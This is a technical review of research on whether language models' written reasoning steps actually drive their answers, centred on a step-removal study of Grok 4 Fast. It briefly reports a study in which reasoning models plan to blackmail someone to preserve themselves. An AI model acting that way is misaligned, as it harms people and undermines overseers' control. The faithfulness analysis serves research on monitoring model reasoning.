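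They measured attention in two open models, using 50 examples per task, and the results fit redundant steps at least as well as decorative ones. They expected attention to the written steps to fall more between early and late layers where the steps were decorative. On GSM8K, necessity was 55% for Qwen3-0.6B and 5% for Qwen3-8B, but attention fell by nearly the same amount, 20% and 23%. Qwen3-8B's attention fell further on film reviews, by 35%, although its necessity there was higher, at 15%. Perhaps the larger model still uses its written arithmetic even though it rarely needs any single step. However, attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses.

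The revised paper also proves that SLRC is a "consistent causal estimator", meaning that the measured score approaches the true effect of the edits as the number of examples grows. We can attribute a changed answer to the deleted step only if we assume that the deletion alters nothing else that affects the answer, and that the model would have repeated its original answer if nothing had been deleted. Even if both assumptions hold, the test estimates the effect of deleting one step while its neighbours stay in place. For the model that worked out 17 × 24 twice, that effect is zero, but this doesn't show that the model didn't use the step.

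### Corrupting the neighbours as well

One way to deal with redundancy is to also damage the steps that might make up for the loss of the one being tested. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) test each step twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with them corrupted. In a post about the work, they distinguish two ways a step can contribute. In the AND case, the answer depends on both the step and the earlier ones, so damaging the step is enough to change it. In the OR case, either the step or the earlier ones are enough to produce the answer, as when a model checks a result it has already reached, so a removal test misses the step's contribution.

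Their True Thinking Score averages the two effects:

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)| + |P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)| ).

Here s is the step, C is everything before it, s′ and C′ are corrupted versions, and a is the answer the model gives after its full trace. To corrupt a step, the researchers shift its numbers by up to 3 in either direction, or delete the step if it has no numbers. They then cut the trace off after the step, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability of a. Because the formula uses absolute values, a harmful step scores as highly as a helpful one.

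Some made-up probabilities show how this works:

| Role of the step | Earlier steps intact: P(a) with s, then s′ | Earlier steps corrupted: P(a) with s, then s′ | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.95, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.40 |
| OR | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Decorative | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0 |

Even by this more generous measure, many steps have almost no effect. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score of the models compared. A few steps account for most of the effect. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

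Two further experiments suggest that the score reflects how much a step matters to the answer. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps and asked again, the model kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps.

They also used the scores to intervene in the network. They computed the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to corrupted steps that a model had been ignoring. If this difference makes a model use a step, the model should now follow the planted error. At the most responsive layer, the distilled Qwen model's answer flipped from right to wrong in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems. The rate was 1.5% when the difference was computed from simple removal scores, and 4% when a random direction was added. In a distilled Llama model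 the gap was much smaller, with rates of 17.6% for the original method and 10.5% for simple removal.

Still, the method probably makes some useful steps look decorative, for two reasons.

The first limitation is that the test forces an answer immediately after the step. A model stopped after 17 × 20 = 340 may have little chance of answering 408, whether the line is intact or corrupted. The line then scores near zero, even though the calculation depends on it two steps later. This may partly explain why later steps score higher on average. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as greedy and say that it can miss some causal pathways.

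The second is that corrupting the context changes only its numbers. In one of the paper's examples, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Corrupting the check changes the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether the earlier steps are intact or corrupted. The earlier steps already end in "cot x", which contains no number to corrupt, so the answer survives in the corrupted context and the model can copy it. The test therefore can't show whether the check would let the model reach the answer if the earlier steps didn't contain it.

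### Looking for the smallest set that works

Another approach is to keep removing steps until no more can be removed, which can give very different results from removing each step on its own. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports deletions on MATH-500 for four models, with a judge producing the answer from the remaining steps. More than 90% of steps could be removed individually at each of five difficulty levels, and the few critical steps were not concentrated in the hardest problems.

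*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) instead looks for the smallest group of steps that preserves the prediction. By that measure, 58% of steps were redundant on easy problems, 46% on medium ones and 34% on hard ones. The two papers used different set-ups, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is consistent with redundancy, since a model might be able to do without any one of ten steps and still need six or seven of them.

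A necessity score also depends partly on how researchers divide the text and how wordy the prompt makes the model. In the same work, 51% of the text was redundant when the researchers divided it by sentence, 46% by numbered step and 33% by paragraph. Asking for concise reasoning lowered redundancy from 46% to 32%.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) carried out the most careful search for necessary steps, reported in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They studied five open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. To establish that the trace as a whole was necessary, they kept a problem only if the model solved it with its trace and failed at least four times out of five without one. They then removed "shortcut" steps, which stated the answer or were enough on their own for the model to reach it, and cut the trace at the earliest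 point from which the model could already answer.

From what remained they searched for a core that passed two tests. It had to be sufficient, which meant that the model gave the correct answer in at least four of five attempts after reading it. It also had to be *attainable*, meaning that the model might plausibly have written it:

attainability(T) = 1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(full trace)) / (PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full trace)).

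PPL is perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model, given the question. The score is 1 for steps with the same perplexity as the full trace and 0 for steps with the same perplexity as the answer given alone. Without this condition, the single line "the answer is 408" would count as a perfect core.

Trying every subset of steps would take far too long, so the researchers ranked the steps and removed them one by one, restoring any step whose removal made the remaining trace fail either test. The best ranking used the model's gradients to estimate how strongly each step influenced later ones. With this ranking, the remaining core was 18–31% of the shortened trace, depending on the model and the problems.

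The core is constructed so that removing any further step makes the remainder fail a test. Yet the same paper notes that removing one step from a full trace often has no measurable effect. So, for the same model and problem, a step can look dispensable in the full trace but become necessary once the steps that could replace it are gone. The model fails all of these problems without its reasoning. This is the clearest evidence that a model can depend on its trace even when step necessity is low.

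There may be no single correct core, though. Removing steps in random order gave cores only slightly larger than the best method's in most cases, at 22–33%, and smaller ones for one model on one set of problems. Ranking steps with an outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave larger cores, at 31–43%. When Gemini labeled individual steps as important or removable, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small classifiers trained on the reasoning model's activations reached about 80%. Reading a trace may therefore be an unreliable way to tell the important steps from the padding.

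Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set a higher bar for calling a step necessary. They replace a step, let a model write a new continuation, and repeat this k times. Each new chain gets a validity score V from 0 to 1, and the step's necessity is about one minus the average score, 1 − (1/k) Σ V. A step counts as dispensable if the model can complete a valid chain without it, even if the original continuation relied on it.

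Pruning by this rule cut Qwen-2.5-72B's GSM8K solutions from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. On AIME problems, it barely shortened the solutions, from 12.5 steps to 12.3. Hard problems leave fewer ways to reach the answer after a step is removed than easy ones do. The procedure uses the known correct answer to decide which chains to prune, so the accuracy gain is weak evidence of how the model would perform without that answer.

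### Comparing the written logic with the model's dependence

All the measures so far test whether a step affects the final answer. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) also examine what each step depends on. They have a capable language model draw a graph of the reasoning, linking each step to a smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. For Route A, the graph would link 340 + 68 = 408 to the lines that produced 340 and 68. The researchers then measure which earlier steps the model's predictions actually depend on.

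Write σ(Aᵢ) for the steps that the graph says support step Aᵢ. The model's total dependence on earlier steps splits into two parts:

D₂ = Σ I(Aᵢ; σ(Aᵢ) | q)

D₁ = Σ I(Aᵢ; other earlier steps | q, σ(Aᵢ)),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the final answer counts as one of the Aᵢ. D₂ is dependence that the written logic accounts for, and D₁ is dependence that it doesn't. Unfaithfulness is D₁/(D₁ + D₂). Inefficiency is the share of the same total that belongs to steps with no path to the answer in the graph.

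This treats the double calculation more sensibly. If the answer traces back to Route A in the graph, Route B is off the path. But 425 − 17 = 408 still depends on the line that produced 425, and the measure captures that dependence. As long as the model is already confident in 408 after Route A, the second calculation counts as inefficient but faithful.

To check the measure, the researchers planted known influences. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct its own earlier answer, told it that an expert agreed, and instructed it not to mention this. On MATH, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, while the score for the whole response stayed about the same. When they secretly supplied an outline of the solution instead, the score for the whole response rose from 17.7% to 18.9% on MATH and from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that require combining several facts.

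The inefficiency score also changed with the prompt as expected. On MATH it was 35.6% with the ordinary prompt, 17.7% when the prompt discouraged redundant reasoning, and 48.5% when it asked for more detail on off-path steps. Deleting all off-path steps and asking for the answer again changed accuracy by no more than half a point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

Some of the shifts in unfaithfulness are small, and all the results depend on another model drawing the graph correctly. But planting a known influence and checking that the score changes is a better validation than the step-removal test has had.

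Most of these alternatives need token probabilities, activations or control over the trace, which companies often don't offer for their commercial models. Basu and Chakraborty's test needs only text, so they could run it on both settings of Grok 4 Fast.

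## Grok 4 Fast with reasoning on and off

Two of the sixteen entries in the step-removal study are the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Basu and Chakraborty call it Grok-4 in their tables, but their methods section says they requested Grok-4-fast-reasoning and Grok-4-fast-non-reasoning, which are the two settings of Grok 4 Fast. Grok 4 is a different model. According to xAI, Grok 4 Fast matches Grok 4's benchmark results for 98% less money.

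The researchers tested the model with reasoning on and off on two datasets: SST-2, which asks whether short film reviews are positive or negative, and GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. The shuffling row gives the share of random reorderings that changed the answer.

| | Reviews, reasoning on | Reviews, reasoning off | Mathematics, reasoning on | Mathematics, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
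| Step necessity | 1.4% | 7.2% | 15.7% | 6.5% |
| Step sufficiency | 96.8% | 89.7% | 83.1% | 40.1% |
| Changed by shuffling | 7.7% | 32% | 16% | 4.4% |
| SLRC | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

### Opposite results on reviews and mathematics

The paper's abstract gives only the film-review figures, where necessity was 7.2% without reasoning and 1.4% with it. On mathematics, necessity is higher with reasoning. The paper describes this as "comparable performance on math", although the gap is 9.2 percentage points, compared with 5.8 on film reviews.

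SLRC, the score that combines necessity and sufficiency, still ranks reasoning mode lower on mathematics:

reasoning on: 0.157 × (1 − 0.831) = 0.157 × 0.169 ≈ 0.027

reasoning off: 0.065 × (1 − 0.401) = 0.065 × 0.599 ≈ 0.039

On mathematics, necessity is 2.4 times as high with reasoning on, but the other factor in SLRC is 3.5 times as high with reasoning off, so SLRC is higher with reasoning off. With the same sufficiency, reasoning mode would have needed a necessity of 23% to match it. Necessity and SLRC therefore rank the two modes differently on how much they depend on their steps. Both SLRC values are also very close to zero on a scale that runs to 1.

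Basu and Chakraborty also report that reasoning mode had 48% necessity on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They suggest that these questions require the model to combine several clinical findings rather than retrieve an answer. That may be right, but 48% is above their own 20% threshold for steps that matter, which is hard to reconcile with their description of this mode as decorative. They say they ran the non-reasoning setting on all six tasks, but their tables don't include its MedQA result, so readers can't tell whether switching reasoning on raised or lowered necessity there.

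The "decorative" label also requires evidence that writing steps does little to improve accuracy, but the tables don't include Grok 4 Fast's accuracy with or without steps on any task.

### How the three edits compare

The test's three edits leave the model with very different amounts of its own reasoning. A removal leaves nearly all the steps in place, while a single-step probe leaves almost none. If a model relies on the steps it sees, the probe should change far more answers than the removal.

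On mathematics with reasoning on, the rate of changed answers was nearly the same whichever steps the model saw. Answers changed 15.7% of the time with one step missing, 16% with the steps shuffled, and 16.9% with only one step left (100% minus the sufficiency of 83.1%). This flat rate looks more like a background level of changed answers than dependence on particular steps. The re-asking process could produce such changes, for example if a reply runs out of room or the software misreads a number. The 15.7% is therefore weak evidence that the model needed its visible steps more with reasoning on.

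With reasoning off, the same three figures are 6.5%, 4.4% and 59.9%. This is roughly what one would expect if the model uses the working it sees and that working contains more than it needs. The model does well when a line is missing or the lines are out of order, but badly when it sees only a single line. On this evidence, the visible steps matter more to the non-reasoning mode on mathematics, even though its necessity score is lower. SLRC ranks the two modes the same way because it includes sufficiency.

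The 59.9% has another possible explanation. Reasoning mode can re-solve the problem in a hidden trace, whatever step it is shown, while non-reasoning mode can only work through the problem in its reply. The high failure rate could therefore mean only that non-reasoning mode needs some working, not necessarily the working it originally wrote.

The results on film reviews are stranger. With reasoning off, the model changed its answer 7.2% of the time after a removal, 10.3% when it saw only one step and 32% after a shuffle, even though a shuffled reply contains every step and should be at least as informative as any one of them. With reasoning on, the rates were lower but in the same order, at 1.4%, 3.2% and 7.7%. The paper prints the wording of its removal and single-step requests but not of its shuffle requests, so a difference in wording might explain the pattern.

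The non-reasoning mode changed its answers three to five times as often as the reasoning mode under every edit, including the one that deleted nothing. The main result may therefore reflect that the non-reasoning mode is generally less stable when asked about the same review again. A request showing all the steps in their original order would have measured that instability directly, but the protocol doesn't include one.

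### What about 500 questions can support

Each result in the table rests on between 493 and 500 questions. That is enough to rule out an unlucky draw of questions as the explanation for the gaps in necessity. The removals within one reply aren't independent of each other, so the cautious assumption is that each question is all or nothing, with either every removal changing the answer or none. Applied to 500 questions on that assumption, the Wilson method, which the paper uses for its confidence intervals, gives these 95% ranges:

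| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.7–2.9% | 5.2–9.8% |
| Mathematics | 12.8–19.1% | 4.7–9.0% |

The ranges don't overlap on either task. If each run started with 500 questions, at most seven dropped out, so selective exclusion isn't much of a concern.

The wording of the prompt is a bigger concern. Basu and Chakraborty tried an alternative prompt on DeepSeek-V3.2 that asked it to break down the sentiment indicators one by one. Necessity on 100 film reviews rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, an 8.7-point increase that is larger than the 5.8-point gap between Grok 4 Fast's two modes. Accuracy fell from 95% to 76%, so the alternative was a poor prompt, but nobody has shown that the Grok gap would remain with a better alternative.

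Film reviews also give any model little reason to depend on its steps. To test this, the researchers wrote synthetic reviews, some with one clear cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Step necessity rose from 3% on the clear reviews to 35% on the conflicting ones for Claude Opus, and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers didn't report this experiment for Grok 4 Fast. Reviews with conflicting cues would be better for comparing its two modes, because a model has more to weigh before it answers.

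Each mode worked from steps it had written, so the comparison changes both the mode reading the steps and the steps themselves. Necessity is the share of steps that are critical, so a longer reply can lower it even if the model depends just as much on the critical steps. If a non-reasoning reply to a film review has ten steps, of which 0.72 on average are critical (7.2%), a reasoning-mode reply with the same number of critical steps would need about 51 steps to bring the share down to 1.4%. The six models whose step counts the paper lists averaged between 7 and 12 steps on reviews, so length alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

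On mathematics it could, because non-reasoning mode would only have to write 2.4 times as many steps as reasoning mode. Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2 differ by slightly more than that, averaging 2.8 and 7.0 steps per problem. A model that has already solved the problem in a hidden trace might well write a shorter account of it. The paper's step counts don't cover Grok 4 Fast, so this remains a guess. Giving each mode the other's steps would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the mode.

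A reader could answer several of these questions from the individual responses, which would show step counts, accuracy and the wrong answers that followed each edit. Basu and Chakraborty offer the raw responses and their evaluation code only on request.

### The "without RL" label

Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low step necessity of Grok 4 Fast's reasoning mode to a lack of reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning tasks. They list it among models that produce thinking tokens without having had such RL, which they conclude is what makes a model use its steps. In their abstract, they count xAI among three laboratories whose models provide independent confirmation of this.

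xAI's own documents contradict the label. Its announcement of September 19, 2025 credits "large-scale reinforcement learning" for the model's ability to match Grok 4 with 40% fewer thinking tokens on average. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which carries the same date, is more specific. It lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, from verifiable rewards and from grading by models, together with supervised fine-tuning. Verifiable rewards are the signal in reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, the standard way of training a model to reason. The card doesn't say which tasks had such rewards or how much of the training they made up, but "not RL-trained" is wrong.

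The paper includes a caveat that xAI had not disclosed whether the reasoning mode used such training, and that the classification rests on "its behavioural profile". The claim about disclosure was out of date, because both documents had been public for about six months when the first version of the paper appeared. Relying on the behavioural profile makes the argument circular, because the researchers inferred from low necessity that the model lacked RL, then counted the model as evidence that necessity is low without RL.

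Even if the label were correct, it could not explain a difference between the two modes in the way the paper suggests, because the modes share one set of weights and any reinforcement learning changed both. Training can still teach a model to respond differently to different prompts, as Qwen3's did, so one mode may have been trained more than the other. But that would most likely favour the reasoning mode, which the paper describes as untrained.

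Under the corrected label, Grok 4 Fast was trained with reinforcement learning but still scored very low on film reviews, which counts against the rule it was supposed to support.

The test almost certainly never touched the thinking tokens, which is a more basic problem for the paper's claim that they "remain decorative." Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*, which uses the successor Grok 4.1 Fast as its example, says that the response includes a count of reasoning tokens but no field for their content. The company behind Grok, which now calls itself SpaceXSI in its documentation, encrypts the reasoning it returns, according to SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*. An outside tester can delete sentences only from the visible steps, so the 1.4% doesn't measure how much the hidden trace contributed.

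### Looking for a replication

Nobody appears to have published the same step-removal test on another hybrid model in both modes. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports deletion results for four models, including DeepSeek-R1, but compares models and difficulty levels rather than modes.

Repeating the original experiment has also become difficult. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* lists both settings of Grok 4 Fast. The old names still work, but xAI now redirects them to Grok 4.3, with low reasoning effort for one and none for the other. Anyone who reruns the test under those names will get results for Grok 4.3 without an error message. The paper doesn't date its runs, and any made through xAI after the retirement would also have used Grok 4.3. Newer models can't be used for the comparison because users can't switch reasoning off in Grok 4.5, 4.6 or 4.7.

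The closest published comparison comes from Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They studied Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning on and off, using 30 problems each from GSM8K and two years of AIME, and ten responses to each problem. They deleted nothing. At each step they had the model finish the response 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. If s is everything before the step and a is the step, its importance is

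A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the probability of reaching the original answer from just before the step, and Q(s, a) is the probability from just after it. They call a step consequential when they are at least 95% confident that it changes this probability by more than 10 percentage points.

In one example, a long solution to a geometry problem, the model twice suspects a mistake. It first checks the set-up of the problem, and the probability doesn't move. It then checks the coordinates of one point and finds a sign error, and the probability rises from about 52% to about 94%.

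Consequential steps made up a much larger share of the text with reasoning off than with it on. This matches the direction of Grok 4 Fast's result on film reviews, but this experiment used mathematics, where Grok's necessity scores showed the opposite pattern. Length also complicates the comparison. Responses had dozens of steps with reasoning off, sometimes more than a hundred, and from hundreds to over a thousand with it on. The researchers excluded the reasoning-on responses that had more than 600 steps. A response with three consequential steps in 500 scores 0.6%, while a response with only one in 50 scores 2%.

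Each step in a long trace may also contribute less to the answer. When Qwen3-1.7B got a problem wrong in reasoning mode, its probability of giving that wrong answer had climbed gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. In non-reasoning mode, sudden climbs were more common than gradual ones for all three sizes of Qwen3 tested. Many small contributions can settle an answer even if no single step passes the 10-point threshold.

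In 61% of responses with reasoning on, the model's chance of reaching the correct answer was above 50% at the first step and stayed there, compared with 24% of responses with reasoning off. From this, Du and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that reasoning mode helps because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

A high probability at the first step doesn't show that the model already has the answer, because the probability is measured by letting the model write out the rest of its reasoning. It shows that the model will probably reach the answer if it is allowed to think. Similarly, a person who can reliably do long division has a high chance of success before writing the first digit, but still needs to write out the working. The paper makes nearly the same point about a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. A step that works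 out part of the expression can be logically necessary and still have an importance of zero, because the model would have produced some equivalent step anyway.

The experiment by Du and colleagues therefore supports the narrower claim that individual steps redirect Qwen3-1.7B less often in reasoning mode. It also examined different text. Du and colleagues could resample from inside Qwen3's trace because the trace is exposed, whereas the Grok test covered only the visible steps. Any researcher with a copy of Qwen3's weights could make a direct comparison by deleting visible steps from its replies in both modes.

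## What happens when the model is asked again: fresh reasoning, cut-off outputs and sampling

The step-removal test sends the model a new request containing the question and an edited copy of the visible steps. The model answers from the beginning, and the test never interrupts it in the middle of its reasoning. The score therefore depends on how the model handles this second request as well as on how it used its steps in the first. A hybrid model may handle the second request very differently with reasoning switched on than with it off.

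### The question is still in the prompt

Basu and Chakraborty print the wording they used for film reviews:

- Removal: `Based on this reasoning, "positive" or "negative"? Review: "{text}" {remaining steps} Sentiment:`
- Single step: `Based ONLY on: "{step}" Review: "{text}" Sentiment:`

Both requests include the whole review, so a model can ignore the steps and judge the review again. The single-step request is also contradictory, because it includes the review after an instruction to use only the step.

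The researchers used the same settings for these follow-up requests as for the original reply, so a model in reasoning mode still had reasoning switched on when it answered them.

Take an invented review: "Clumsy, overlong, and I can't wait to see it again." Suppose that in either mode the model answers "positive" after writing three visible steps:

1. "Clumsy" and "overlong" are criticisms.
2. Wanting to see the film again is strong praise.
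3. One remark outweighs the others.

The experimenter deletes step 2. With reasoning off, the request ends in "Sentiment:", so the model will probably give a label straight away. The prompt still contains the review, but the two remaining steps mention the criticisms and a decisive remark. Suppose deleting step 2 changes the answer to "negative", and deleting either of the other steps has no effect. Necessity is then 1/3, because one of the three deletions changes the answer.

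With reasoning on, the model writes a new hidden trace before it gives the label. In that trace, it goes back over the review and again notes the wish to see the film again, which is the step that was deleted. It answers "positive", and necessity is 0/3. Because the model redid the deleted step where the experimenter couldn't edit it, the lower score doesn't mean that the model needed reasoning less.

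The original hidden trace also goes untested, because the experimenter neither edits it nor includes it in the follow-up request. In reasoning mode, the test therefore compares two answers that each followed a different complete hidden trace.

A simple formula shows how large the effect could be. Let r be the share of follow-up requests in which the model re-solves the question. Let n be the rate of changed answers when it relies on the steps shown, and e the rate when it re-solves. Then

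observed necessity = (1 − r) × n + r × e.

Suppose n is 30% and e is 1%. The observed necessity is 27.1% if the model re-solves the problem 10% of the time, and about 2.5% if it does so 95% of the time. The score falls by a factor of eleven, even though the model depends on the steps just as heavily whenever it uses them.

Models often restore deleted reasoning when they are allowed to continue the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four open reasoning models in a scenario where a model may blackmail someone to preserve itself. They replaced one sentence of the trace at a time and sampled 100 continuations from that point. The deleted idea often came back later in the trace, so they also counted how many interventions it took to keep it out.

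When the researchers measured only the effect of replacing a sentence, every type of sentence seemed to matter about equally. When they looked only at continuations where the deleted idea never returned, sentences that planned the blackmail had a clearly larger effect, while statements about self-preservation had almost none. Deleting a step once can therefore hide its importance, because the model may write it again. Researchers can check whether the step has returned only if they can see the trace.

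### When a failed reply counts as a changed answer

Solving the problem again lowers the necessity score, while failed replies raise it because any reply other than the original answer, even an empty one, counts as a change under the test's formula.

One cause of empty replies is the output limit, the maximum number of tokens a request may produce. On many services, the hidden trace counts towards the same limit as the visible reply. A limit that is ample for a one-word label with reasoning off can therefore run out during a hidden trace, before the model produces the label. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, ran all ten of their vision-language models with reasoning off because some models' traces looped until they reached the limit.

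Suppose 10% of a model's follow-up replies are empty and the rest repeat its original answer. The model would score 10% on necessity and 90% on sufficiency, even though no step made any difference. If every follow-up reply were empty, it would score 100% on necessity, 0% on sufficiency and a perfect 1 on SLRC.

Misread answers have the same effect. Basu and Chakraborty first scored AG News, a task that sorts news stories into four topics, with a parser (the code that extracts the answer from a reply) that searched for topic names in a fixed order, starting with "world". A reply that mentioned the world in passing and then chose "business" could be recorded as "world". Claude Opus appeared to have 27% accuracy and 73% necessity with this parser, but had 86% accuracy and 3.5% necessity with a corrected one that checks the last three lines of the reply first.

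An accuracy of 27% on a four-way choice is hard to overlook, since guessing would give 25%. But accuracy comes from the original replies. If a fault affects only the follow-up replies, accuracy stays normal and necessity still rises. Several results in the revised paper deserve a second look for this reason:

| Model and task | Accuracy | Changed with one step missing | Changed with only one step shown |
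|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, AG News | 81.2% | 2.4% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, AG News | 78.4% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AG News | 35.6% | 75.8% | 75.3% |
| Nemotron-Ultra, MedQA | 26.2% | 73.2% | 75.9% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely changes its answer when one step is missing but often does when only one is left, as one would expect if its steps are redundant. The distilled Llama model got 78.4% of the stories right at first, but it changed its answer in 84% of the removals, even though the story and nearly all its reasoning were still in its input. Picking one of the four topics at random would have changed the answer only 75% of the time.

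Strong dependence on every step would also make both rates high. But it is hard to see why losing one sentence would make a model that can classify the story repeat its own answer less often than chance. Empty or misread replies are a simpler explanation. The distilled model's figures give an SLRC of 0.67, far above the 0.28 that the paper describes as moderate dependence.

Two other results look suspicious for similar reasons. On film reviews, o4-mini had a sufficiency of 1.6%, so it almost never gave its original answer when shown only the review and one step. With only two possible answers, guessing would match the original half the time. Either o4-mini reversed itself on nearly every review or most of the replies contained no readable answer. The hidden trace may have used up the output limit. The service's content filter may also have blocked requests, since the researchers moved another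 o4-mini test from film reviews to mathematics to avoid it.

When asked for a bare answer, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on one task and 2% on GSM8K. Every task in the study except GSM8K offers two to five options, so guessing would get at least 20% right. Perhaps the model began to reason and reached its output limit before answering. That would also cast doubt on the 2%, and therefore on the 94-point gain that puts Kimi's mathematics in the scaffolding category. The scores don't prove a fault, but checking the raw replies would quickly settle both cases, as it would for the distilled Llama model.

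Researchers can at least show how much their results depend on unreadable answers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tests whether models adjust their answers when a value in the problem changes. Its main analysis counts missing or unreadable answers as failures to adjust, and a second analysis excludes them. The estimated gap is larger when they count as failures. The same comparison for step removal would show how much of the necessity score came from replies with no answer.

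### Chance changes and the missing baseline

Even at a temperature of 0, the same prompt often produces different replies. Servers process many requests together, and the order in which the hardware adds up numbers can vary with the load. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they can reverse a near-tie between two tokens, which may change everything after that point. This has many more chances to happen in a long hidden trace than in a one-word reply, but two traces that differ in wording can still arrive at the same answer. So it isn't obvious whether answers should be noisier with reasoning on or off.

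Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, measured this kind of noise almost incidentally. They had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B answer the same questions from the same stored traces twice, always picking the most probable token. Between 1.3% and 6.5% of the answers changed, depending on the condition, although nothing had been edited. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The answers were short free text, and some of the changes may have been in wording only. Still, the range is uncomfortably close to Grok 4 Fast's 1.4% and 7.2% on film reviews.

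Sampling settings complicate the comparison further, because developers may recommend different ones for each mode. Qwen3's developers recommend a temperature of 0.6 with reasoning on and 0.7 with it off. Researchers who follow such recommendations compare modes with different amounts of randomness, but those who set both temperatures to 0 may run one mode in a way its developer advises against.

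When a model samples at random, a single changed answer between two runs is weak evidence that a change in the prompt caused it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) adds a hint to questions that a model got wrong and records whether the answer moves to the hinted one. It samples at a temperature of 0.7 and doesn't match the random draws in the two runs question by question. The paper therefore treats a changed answer as an observed difference between two samples, and doesn't claim that the answer would have stayed the same without the hint.

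The remedy is to re-ask with all the steps in place and count how often the answer changes anyway. Here is an example with made-up figures:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed after removing a step | 7% | 2% |
| Answers changed with nothing removed | 6% | 1% |
| Difference | 1 point | 1 point |

Judging by the raw scores, the model seems to depend on its steps more than three times as much with reasoning off as with it on. The whole gap came from instability, and the two modes are level once that is subtracted.

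Subtraction is an approximation, because a chance change can also cancel a real one. If there are two possible answers, and chance changes are independent of the effect of the removal, the real effect is

(observed rate − baseline rate) / (1 − 2 × baseline rate).

That gives 1.1% with reasoning off and 1.0% with it on, so the correction hardly matters for small baselines. It matters more for an unstable model. For example, if the baseline is 20% and the observed rate is 26%, the difference is 6 points, but the formula gives a real effect of 10%.

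The baseline also has to be precise. With 500 questions and one unedited request for each, a 6% baseline has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 1-point differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Repeating each request, as Nikankin and colleagues did in their search for a core, makes the result less dependent on a single unlucky sample.

Even a harmless edit can change a model's answer, and asking again without an edit won't detect that. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference between the two rates is too small to distinguish from chance, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

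They propose comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one, preferably a paraphrase that changes about the same proportion of the text. When they applied this to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. The method still detected gender bias in a task that infers people's occupations from their biographies. For step removal, the equivalent would be to reword a step instead of deleting it. If rewording changes the answer as often as deletion does, the answer didn't depend on the step's content.

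These baselines correct for faults that raise measured necessity, but they can't correct for re-solving. A model that works everything out afresh will rarely change its answer whether or not a step is missing, so both rates are near zero and the difference between them can't be used to tell how much the model needs to reason.

### Filler in place of the missing reasoning

Deleting reasoning also changes the form of the text, because the reasoning becomes shorter or stops abruptly. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) separated the effects of form and content. It used Qwen3-8B on a task in which the model follows a group conversation and decides at a given moment whether to speak up or stay silent. With reasoning off, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with reasoning on.

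They then altered the trace. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of matching length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which is what the model does with reasoning off. Much of the effect therefore came from breaking the reasoning format, which pushed the model into its non-reasoning behaviour regardless of what the lost text contained. The 27.7% figure alone therefore doesn't show that the second half of the reasoning settled more than a quarter of the decisions.

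Decisions changed 12.6 percentage points less often when the model kept the first half of its real trace than when it was given filler (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸). So the content of the reasoning influenced the decisions, though much less than the raw rates would suggest. This difference measures what the retained half contributed, not how much the model lost with the deleted half.

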